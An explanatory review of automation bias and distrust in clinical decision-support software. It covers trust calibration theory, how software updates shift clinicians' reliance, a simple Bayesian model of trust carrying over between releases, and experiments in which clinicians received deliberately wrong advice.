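# Automation bias and distrust in clinical decision-support software: how experience with earlier versions shapes later reliance

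## What decision-support software does and how reliance on it goes wrong

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a risk score about a particular patient. Hospitals and clinics use it to find tumours on scans, catch dangerous prescriptions and identify patients whose condition is getting worse. Physicians still make the final decision, for ethical and legal reasons, as Küper, Lodde and colleagues note in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). The effect of CDS on patients therefore depends on how clinicians respond to it, and they can accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Past experience may push them toward either mistake. When manufacturers update or replace a product, clinicians often remember how the old version performed. Those it served well may let the new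 version's errors through, while those who spent years dismissing its false alarms may ignore a new version that works.

### Marks, alerts and written advice

Some CDS analyzes medical images, for example to outline a suspicious area on a mammogram or estimate how likely a mole is to be malignant. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, 223 dermatologists rated pictures of skin lesions on a sliding scale from benign to malignant. They then saw a simulated AI rating next to their own and could move the slider again.

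Other products put alerts into the electronic patient record. A doctor enters a prescription and a box appears with a warning about the dose, or a nurse opens a chart and finds a high risk score for sepsis. A rule or statistical model analyzes the data in the record and triggers an alert when the result passes a threshold. Clinicians can usually override an alert, which means dismissing it without doing what it advises. A tool's positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct.

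The newest form of decision support is written advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. OpenEvidence, a US platform that answers clinicians' medical questions, grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, and clinicians often asked about topics outside their specialty, where they are presumably less able to spot a mistake. The company now offers to build the service into hospitals' electronic health records at no charge, according to Hughes (2026) in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*.

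Written advice can also arrive as an alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one tool that works this way, AI Consult, at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the record system sends the notes so far to a language model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may leave unopened, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

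### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief about how reliable a tool is, while reliance is what the user does with the tool's output. The two tend to go together, but not always. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise cites earlier research in which people took advice despite reservations about its source. A junior doctor on a crowded night shift might think poorly of the sepsis alert and still order the blood test because ordering it is quicker than disputing the alert. A radiologist might praise a detection tool in a survey but skip most of its marks at work.

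Küper and colleagues measured both trust and reliance in the same dermatologists. After the rating task, the dermatologists scored their agreement with five statements about the tool, such as "I believe in the system". These trust scores accounted for 5.8% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the advice. The link is real, but too weak to predict from a doctor's stated opinion how that doctor will respond to the next recommendation.

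### Counting the errors

Automation bias means accepting a tool's output instead of checking for oneself, so that the user repeats the tool's errors. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes in full the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. The definition covers two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor withholds a safe drug because of a false alert. An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no warning, as when a doctor signs a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both among people who worked with faulty alerts. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious diseases, predicts that language models will also cause commission errors, such as starting HIV treatment too early in a patient with a cryptococcal infection.

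Omission errors are easy to overlook because an absent alert gives the clinician nothing to accept or dismiss. Good experience with the software may also encourage these errors more than any others. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are reportedly most ready to stop looking for further evidence when the machine's output is "normal", and people are least likely to catch an error in a system that has generally been reliable.

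Two rates describe how reliance goes wrong when the software does give a recommendation. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the user accepts, and under-reliance is the share of correct recommendations that the user rejects. Suppose a tool gives a clinician 100 recommendations, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and she responds as follows.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
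| Right advice | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong advice | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All advice | 70 | 30 | 100 |

She rejected 20 of the 80 right recommendations, an under-reliance of 25%, and accepted 10 of the 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance of 50%. Because one clinician can make both errors, clinicians should not be sorted into those who trust the software and those who doubt it. If every case is a yes-or-no decision, she is right 70 times, on the 60 right recommendations she accepted and the 10 wrong ones she rejected. Accepting everything would have made her right 80 times, but with an over-reliance of 100%. Whether that would be better depends on how much harm each error does, since a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are not equally harmful.

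A hospital that looked only at its logs would see that she accepts 70% of the advice. That figure fits very different clinicians. A colleague who accepts 70 right recommendations and no wrong ones has an over-reliance of 0% and an under-reliance of 12.5%. Another, who accepts 50 right ones and all 20 wrong ones, has an over-reliance of 100% and an under-reliance of 37.5%. In general, if *p* is the share of advice that is right, *u* is under-reliance and *o* is over-reliance, then

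acceptance rate = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)*o*

For the clinician in the table this gives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. Even when the hospital knows *p*, it has one equation with two unknowns, and to solve it someone must go back and check which recommendations were right. Researchers have the same problem. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often people switched to its answer, but both measures count following good advice and following bad advice together.

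Trust questionnaires are no more informative, because a rising score can accompany either better or worse decisions. Among the dermatologists, higher trust was associated with accepting more of the correct advice when their own first answer was wrong, but also with giving up more correct answers for wrong advice.

Counting how often clinicians give a wrong answer after wrong advice can overstate automation bias, because some would have made the same mistake without the tool. In the same experiment, the simulated tool was wrong on 5 of the 24 pictures. The dermatologists' final answers were wrong in 625 of the 1,115 cases where they received wrong advice (56%), but in 543 of those 625 they had already been wrong before seeing it. They gave up only 82 of 569 correct first answers after wrong advice, about 14%. They also rarely changed their minds when the advice was right, correcting 139 of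 1,384 wrong first answers, about 10%. The researchers counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong, so some of these errors were really indecision. Researchers need a record of the first answer to distinguish automation bias from independent error, though a doctor who has just committed to an answer may be more inclined to defend it than one who sees the advice straight away.

### What changes from one release to the next

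An update may change the model, the threshold, the interface or the patients for whom the manufacturer intends the product. OpenEvidence changed its models publicly. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported three new ones for US clinicians in September 2026. Penda changed the interface of AI Consult. The first version, from February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, whereas the January 2025 version runs in the background of every visit. Its design also lets Penda replace the language model without changing the coloured symbols. An update might also extend a tool from adults to children, for whom a doctor's experience of using the old release with adults is a poor guide.

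Changing the alert threshold can matter as much as changing the model. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 inpatients, 50 will develop sepsis. At the old threshold, the software raises 60 alerts, of which 30 are correct (a positive predictive value of 50%), and misses 20 cases. After the hospital lowers the threshold, the software raises 200 alerts, of which 45 are correct (22.5%), and misses only 5 cases. A nurse who had learned that half of the alerts are correct should now expect fewer than one in four to be, but she can worry less about patients who trigger no alert. A general feeling that the tool has got better or worse doesn't capture these opposite changes.

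Users may not notice that an update has changed their software. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) introduced the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to tell how or why an update changed a tool's behaviour. For example, the same patient data might produce one diagnosis in March and another in April, and the doctor cannot tell whether the software has improved or deteriorated. Hatherley argues that the problem is worst for people who know and trust the old version, because they expect the software to behave as it did before. Some users may assume that the newest version is the best.

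One could object that colleagues also change their minds, and that clinical guidelines change without most doctors knowing why. Hatherley grants that such changes cause trouble among humans too, citing the confusion over protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a doctor can ask a colleague to explain. This reply is weaker for guidelines, because doctors can't question them at the bedside either, though guidelines usually come with published reasons.

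Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, give three reasons why users may not learn what an update changed. Perhaps nobody recorded the change in a usable form. The information may exist, but in technical documents that a clinician has no time to open during acute care. It may also reach the clinician but be too detailed or too abstract to act on. They illustrate the danger with an imaginary stroke-triage tool that has been in use for eight months. New scanner firmware alters the images, so the manufacturer retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts the threshold. Average accuracy rises slightly, but the tool now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and its recommendations for borderline cases flip more often. A doctor who knew the old release well gets no warning that what she learned from it no longer applies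 to these patients.

Average accuracy can hide new errors because it does not show which cases changed. Backward compatibility measures the share of cases the old release got right that the new release also gets right. Suppose the old release was right in 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right in 88, including 72 of the original 80. Backward compatibility is then 72/80, or 90%. The new release is right in eight more cases overall, but it is wrong in eight cases where a clinician could safely follow the old one.

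Ferrario and Hatherley suspect that, at least for a time, clinicians' reliance follows the tool they remember rather than the one they are using now. They write of a user's picture that stays "anchored to an earlier system state". Suppose the clinician in the table still rejects a quarter of the right advice and accepts half of the wrong advice after a new release. If the release is right 95 times in 100, she turns down about 24 good recommendations, up from 20, although the tool is much better. If it is right only 60 times, she accepts 20 errors, up from 10. To find out whether clinicians behave like this, researchers would have to follow the same people across a release and know which advice was right before and after it. Hardly anyone has done this. Raees and Papangelis describe the development of reliance over time as under-explored, and 20 of their 22 studies tested lay people or crowd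 workers.

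## Theories of how experience becomes trust

Almost no studies have followed clinicians from one software release to the next, so predictions about how their reliance changes between releases come mostly from theory. Engineers and psychologists developed the main theories by studying pilots, ship crews and plant operators. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

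### Matching trust to capability

Lee and See describe how well a person's trust fits a system in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches the system's capability. Too much trust leads people to misuse the system, and too little leads them not to use it. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A doctor who trusts a tool that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. With functional specificity, a radiologist might trust a product on pneumonia but doubt it on rib fractures. With temporal specificity, her trust would also change when the product does, such as after an update.

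Trust tends to lag behind changes in a system's reliability. Lee and See report experiments in which a fault in a simulated plant lowered operators' trust most at first, and the effect then faded exponentially. Equations that model this fading effect accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how operators relied on the automation. Trust also failed to recover fully when reliability improved. People who first used an unreliable system trusted and used it less even after it improved, whereas trust held up better when a system started well and then declined. If clinicians behave the same way, a poor first release could reduce their reliance on later versions for some time.

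The theory also distinguishes trust based on a system's performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. A new product has no performance record, so early users may go by its stated purpose. When a familiar product has a new release, users already have a performance record in mind, but it is based on an earlier version. They may also judge the software by its category. A nurse who thinks of it as "another sepsis alert" will expect from it what she expects from sepsis alerts in general.

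### Trust before and during use

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies and sorted their findings into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload. Learned trust comes from experience and has two parts: initial learned trust, which a person brings to a system before using it, and dynamic learned trust, which changes during use. Under this scheme, when software is updated, the dynamic learned trust a doctor developed with the old release becomes her initial learned trust in the new one.

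Disposition alone seems to be a poor predictor of who will miss errors. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%, although one would expect more complacent people to detect fewer. Circumstances may be a better predictor. Errors in a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. By analogy, a specialist may quickly stop using a faulty tool in her own field but keep using it for questions outside it.

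### Complacency

Experience can also change behaviour by changing where people look. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, and explained both in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

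In the experiments behind this idea, as Lee and See describe them, participants monitored a highly reliable automated system alongside other tasks and often missed its failures. When monitoring was their only task, they caught almost all of them. Researchers got the same result with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, which suggests that neither inexperience nor an unrealistic number of faults explains it. Handing the task back to participants for ten minutes made them substantially better at detecting later failures.

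Lee and See mention an argument by the psychologist Neville Moray that checking a reliable system infrequently can be the best policy, because checking takes time and effort and failures are rare. A nurse who double-checked every output of a nearly perfect tool would have less time for her patients. Infrequent checking becomes a problem when an update makes errors more common and a nurse keeps checking at the rate that suited the old version.

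### False alarms and missed events

A warning system can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish two corresponding tendencies in users. Compliance is doing what an alert calls for, and reliance is doing nothing as long as no alert appears. "Responding to alerts" and "relying on silence" are clearer names, because "reliance" usually covers everything a user does with a tool's output.

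In principle, clinicians' readiness to respond to alerts should depend on the positive predictive value, which false alarms lower, and their reliance on silence should depend on the share of silences that are correct, which misses lower. In the earlier sepsis example, lowering the threshold cut the positive predictive value from 50% to 22.5%, which is a reason to respond less readily to alerts. It also cut the share of patients without an alert who had sepsis from about 2.1% (20 of 940) to 0.6% (5 of 800), which is a reason to rely more on silence.

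Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms reduced both compliance (acting on alerts) and reliance (assuming all is well when the system is silent), whereas misses reduced only reliance. Other experiments have found that false alarms mainly affect compliance and misses mainly affect reliance, or that each type of error affects both to some extent. False alarms may have the broader effect because they interrupt the user, while a miss may go unnoticed. If this effect holds in hospitals, an old release that raised too many false alarms could lead nurses to ignore the new version's alerts and check more of the patients it does not flag. The extra checking would take time but would catch some of the misses.

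### When one aid's failure lowers trust in another

The theories so far concern a person's experience with one system. For doubts about an old product to carry over to a new one, users must in some sense treat the two as one thing. Keller and Rice (2009) studied a similar question with devices used side by side. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 people flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to form a single impression of the whole system instead of judging each aid separately, which the researchers call system-wide trust.

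Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that later experiments found the same with four gauges and with eight. In the eight-gauge experiment, only one aid was unreliable, and its false alarms reduced trust in the others more than its misses did. Rice and colleagues then asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in the autopilot, flaps and landing gear than those who read about an uneventful flight. In a second study, of 120 people, reading about a faulty low-fuel light in a rental car similarly reduced trust in the car's other automated devices. The loss was larger among people who said they felt negatively when automation fails, but age, income and education did not predict it. Participants only imagined these events, though,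 and people might act differently in a real aeroplane or car.

Lee and See, however, cite process-control experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describes the question as unresolved. The answer may depend partly on what users can see, since Lee and See say that how specific trust is depends on the information the system presents and on the operator's goals. A new release usually has the same name and place on the screen as the old one, which should make trust or distrust more likely to carry over. None of these experiments tested that, because the devices were all present at the same time and none replaced another.

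*For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes studies in which participants were less willing to trust a person after someone else had betrayed their trust, partly because people tend to see others as members of a group.

### A simple model of a new release

A little arithmetic shows how much difference carry-over could make. Suppose a clinician has seen a tool give *s* correct and *f* incorrect outputs. If she started with no idea how reliable it was, and considered every level of reliability equally likely, then Bayes' rule gives

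expected reliability = (1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*)

In a simple Bayesian model, a clinician's trust is her estimate of the probability that the software's next output will be correct, calculated as (correct outputs + 1) / (total outputs + 2). With no experience, the estimate is 1/2. After 8 correct outputs and 2 incorrect ones, it is 9/12, or 75%. The more outputs she has seen, the less any single one changes her estimate.

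When a new release arrives, she keeps a fraction *k* of her old counts. At *k* = 1 she treats the new release as the same tool, and at *k* = 0 she starts afresh. If the new release then gives *n* outputs, of which a share *q* are correct, her expected reliability becomes

(1 + *ks* + *qn*) / (2 + *k*(*s* + *f*) + *n*)

Suppose a nurse saw 100 alerts from the old release, of which 12 were correct, and 40% of the new release's alerts are correct. She will act on alerts once she believes at least 30% of them are correct, which would make sense if ignoring a correct alert were a little over twice as harmful as acting on a false one. Setting the formula equal to 0.3 gives *n* = 180*k* − 4. She needs to see 176 new alerts if she keeps all her old counts (*k* = 1), and 14 if she keeps a tenth of them (*k* = 0.1). In the first case, she will have ignored about 70 correct alerts before she starts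 to act.

Suppose a doctor's old release was right in 190 of 200 cases, but the new one is right in only 80%. He accepts its output without checking as long as he believes it is at least 90% reliable. His estimate falls to 90% after *n* = 100*k* − 8 cases with the new release, where *k* is the share of his old counts that he keeps. If he keeps all of them, he starts checking only after 92 cases, by which time the tool has made about 18 errors. If he keeps a tenth, he starts at about the third case.

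| Share of old counts kept (*k*) | Bad past: belief on the first day | New alerts until belief reaches 30% | Good past: belief on the first day | New cases until belief is down to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7% | 176 | 94.6% | 92 |
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 86 | 94.1% | 42 |
| 0.1 | 18.3% | 14 | 90.9% | 2 |

All these figures assume that correct outputs arrive at a steady rate, and a lucky or unlucky run would shift them. The first-day beliefs are close together, so a survey on the day of the update might find little difference between a clinician who will change her mind within a week and one who will need months. They differ in how firmly they hold the belief, which a question such as "How reliable do you think this tool is?" does not measure.

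### The learning trap

Contrary to what the model has assumed so far, clinicians often do not find out whether an output was right, partly because of how much they rely on the software. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. People rarely use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their trust has no chance to grow. When they trust a system, they watch it less closely, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. A small initial difference can therefore lead one operator to use the automation and another to work by hand, after which their opinions of it drift further apart.

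In the first example, if the nurse dismisses every alert unread, her belief never rises above 12.7%, however good the new release is. If she reads and follows up one alert in ten, she needs about 1,760 alerts, instead of 176, before her belief reaches 30%. Keeping only a tenth of her old counts would reduce that to 140, but it would not help if she read none of the new alerts.

The doctor who had good experiences with an earlier version may instead fail to notice that a new release is worse. Suppose he checks one output in four, always spots an error when he checks, and assumes the rest are right. If the new release is wrong in 20 of every 100 cases, he notices only 5 of the errors. He still believes the tool is 95% reliable, as before, and the other 15 errors affect his decisions. He would have to check more than half of the outputs for his estimate to fall below 90%. More experience at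 this rate of checking does not help, because he never checked most of the outputs he counts as successes.

How easily users can regain trust in a tool depends on how much of its performance they can see without relying on it. Lee and See point out that an operator who runs a pump manually cannot see how the automatic controller would have run it, whereas someone using a system that highlights possible targets can see its suggestions without following them. Clinical alerts fall somewhere in between. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis warning may learn that it was right when the patient later deteriorates. But if her shift has ended, or a colleague has already started treatment, she may never find out.

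### What the model leaves out

The model gives successes and failures equal weight, but people generally do not. Lee and See report that a system's worst behaviour tends to shape trust in it. If each failure counted three times, the doctor's belief in the old release would be 86% instead of 94.6%, and he would have been checking it all along. Even if the nurse followed up every new alert, a tool that is right 40% of the time would look only about 18% reliable to her in the long run, and her belief in it would never reach 30% with any value of *k* in the table. Extra weight on failures therefore protects against over-reliance but makes under-reliance harder to correct.

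The model also does not account for which errors occurred. A doctor may remember one missed stroke in a young patient longer than fifty harmless false alarms. Trust also depends on how predictable the errors are. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people would rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A clinician who knows that a tool always overestimates risk after surgery can allow for it, but the formula counts each overestimate as a failure.

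Colleagues' reports are also missing, and they could raise or lower trust. False alarms usually slow people's responses to warnings, but Lee and See cite an experiment in which gossip that overstated the alarms' accuracy counteracted this effect. A colleague who has followed up the new alerts could therefore get a sceptical nurse out of the trap. Complaints about the old release could also make a new recruit sceptical without ever having used it. To measure how a person's own experience carries over, researchers would need to separate it from what the person has heard.

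Keeping old beliefs can still be rational. If an update changes only the colour of a button, the old record is excellent evidence and *k* should be close to 1. Forgetting too much can make a doctor distrust a reliable tool. Suppose the doctor's tool is still 95% reliable after the update, but he keeps only a tenth of his old counts and the first output he sees is wrong. His belief drops to 87%, and he starts checking the tool even though its reliability has not changed. If he had kept all his old counts, his belief would have dropped only to 94.1%.

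The right value of *k* depends on how similar the two releases are for each group of patients. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) show in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that old trust remains safe if the new release is still right wherever the user trusted the old one and it was right. If the update changed the tool only for children, a doctor should keep her counts for adults and discard most of those for children. If it lowered the alert threshold, she should trust alerts less and silence more. To make either adjustment, she has to know what changed, and because of update opacity she often doesn't.

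## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

To test whether clinicians catch a tool's errors, researchers choose cases whose correct answers they know and attach advice, some of which they know is wrong. Some teams invent the advice, while others run a real product and pick cases it got wrong. They then compare the clinicians' answers on the cases with wrong advice with answers given without advice, answers from a second group who received only correct advice, or the same clinicians' answers on cases where the advice was correct.

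### Early results

In 2012 Kate Goddard and two colleagues reviewed 74 studies from health care, aviation and other fields. They pooled comparable results and found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so clinicians who would err in 40 of 100 cases on their own would err in about 50 with wrong advice.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), David Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients. One prescription on each patient's list was dangerous. The software gave no alerts for three patients and correct alerts for another three. For the other three, it missed the dangerous prescription and raised an alert about a safe medicine instead. Students missed the danger in 49% of scenarios without alerts,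 8% with correct alerts and 78% with wrong ones. They also left out the safe medicine in 64% of scenarios when a false alert warned against it, compared with 7% without alerts. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the built-in drug reference.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, describes a similar test that Dratsch and colleagues ran in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Next to each image they saw a grade they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested grades were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

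| Readers | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the software's suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on such cases would not have seen the difference between them. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones but doesn't show how the readers did without the software, so some of the errors in the last column may be ones they would have made anyway.

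### Cancers the software did not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that Lunit had failed to mark and 14 harmless cases in which it had marked something.

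On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% with the software, or from ten cancers to between five and six. On harmless cases that the software wrongly marked, their median specificity (the share they cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read alone. Only two did so with the software, although it had put three marks on the images.

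In both sets of cases, the readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Automation bias explains the missed cancers, but not why readers cleared more of the cases with false marks. If the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone, perhaps because they had seen the cases before, that would explain both results. All ten readers used the software in the second round, so the design cannot separate the software's effect from the effect of a second reading.

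The eye-tracking results give some support to automation bias. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 when they read without the software. On cases with false marks, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Both differences are small. In a 30-second reading, a reader would make about 13 fixations instead of 14, which can hardly explain four or five missed cancers. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and judged it harmless. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people followed wrong advice even after viewing all the information they needed to reject it, an effect called "looking but not seeing".

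The finding does not imply that the software harms screening overall. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* notes that a week later the same journal, *Radiology*, published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Taib and colleagues chose a set in which the software missed 14 of 40 cancers to have enough errors to study. To weigh the harm against the benefit, a hospital would need to know how often its own product misses cancers.

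### Right answers given up for wrong ones

A stricter test of automation bias counts only the cases where a clinician abandoned a right answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing.

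In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or 7% of the 560. On average, though, the AI brought the estimates closer to the true percentages. When the experts had no time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on whether a laboratory needs a good estimate or a correct yes-or-no decision at the threshold.

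The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images. The time limit did not change how often they gave up right answers (19 times with it and 19 without), but it made the resulting errors larger, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4. Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and an expert who sees a difficult image again after two weeks may give a different figure. A control group that estimated twice without the AI would have shown how often that happens.

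Researchers have also tested advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases in the summer of 2025. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

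Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, and half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. The drop in scores among physicians who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger than 14 points.

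All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course did not make them immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the model's age matters less than it would if the model had made them. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1 with 72 physicians. It gave both groups flawed advice to test a remedy, so it does not measure how much harm the errors did.

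*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomized tests of language models use written cases. A written case already contains the facts the physician needs to spot a mistake. In a real consultation, wrong advice might also stop her from asking the question that would have exposed the mistake.

### Outcomes that contradict the software

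In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians notice a tool's errors once they see what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments, one with 105 doctors and one with 118. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of their 60 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

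The classification was useless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. After the last patient, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Experiment 1: "high sensitivity" | Experiment 1: "low sensitivity" | Experiment 2: "high sensitivity" | Experiment 2: "low sensitivity" |
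|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Doctors' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Doctors gave a rating of 51 in the first experiment and almost the same rating in the second, where the correct answer was zero. They had probably settled on a middling figure without learning much from the outcomes, even though their rating in the first experiment looks like successful learning. An earlier version of the experiment with members of the public produced the same pattern.

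In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices may have hidden the error from them, in a version of the learning trap. On average they treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover. A doctor who noticed only which group did better would conclude that the AI was right, although the first group did better only because she had treated more of them. To discover the mistake, she had to compare only the treated patients in each group.

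In the second experiment, both groups of patients recovered at the same rate whether or not doctors gave them the drug. The average doctor treated 11 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, which is a reasonable test of whether the drug worked. Because the rating scale had no negative values, chance differences would push the average rating a little above zero, but nowhere near 47. Doctors who gave the drug to more of these patients tended to rate it as more effective. Vinas and colleagues attribute this to a causal illusion in which people credit a treatment when they give it often and patients often recover.

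In the first experiment, the researchers also asked the doctors about their attitudes to AI and how reliable this AI had seemed. Neither answer predicted how closely the doctors followed the classification when they gave the drug. Küper and colleagues similarly found a weak link between trust and reliance among dermatologists, but in other studies clinicians with negative attitudes to AI accepted less of its advice.

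These doctors saw only a label and an outcome, whereas real patients come with histories and test results. Nobody told them whether the AI had passed any testing, and they may have assumed that it had. The researchers recruited them through an online survey platform and relied on their word that they were doctors. The error was also hard to see, because no single patient could reveal it. A radiologist who learns that she and the software missed a particular tumour has much clearer evidence of a mistake. Still, the experiments show that seeing contrary outcomes is not always enough to correct reliance. A clinician could use a deteriorating release for months and see the results in her own patients without changing her opinion of it.

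### Why the rates differ so much

The reported rates range from 7% among the pathologists to about 80% among inexperienced mammogram readers, largely because researchers count different things and divide by different totals. For example, the dermatologists' answers in Küper and colleagues' study can produce three very different figures.

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong final answers, as a share of cases with wrong advice | 625 of 1,115 (56%) |
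| Right first answers given up, as a share of right first answers followed by wrong advice | 82 of 569 (14%) |
| Right first answers given up, as a share of all cases | 82 of 5,352 (1.5%) |

The 80% for inexperienced mammogram readers resembles the measure in the first row, and the pathologists' 7% resembles the one in the third. Rosbach and colleagues note that their rate agrees with the 6% to 11% in Goddard's review, but this agreement means little unless the studies had similar shares of wrong advice. A rate calculated over all cases falls when the tool makes fewer errors, even if clinicians still accept every error. The measure in the second row is the most useful for comparing two releases of a product, because it depends least on how often the tool is wrong and how often clinicians would have been wrong without it.

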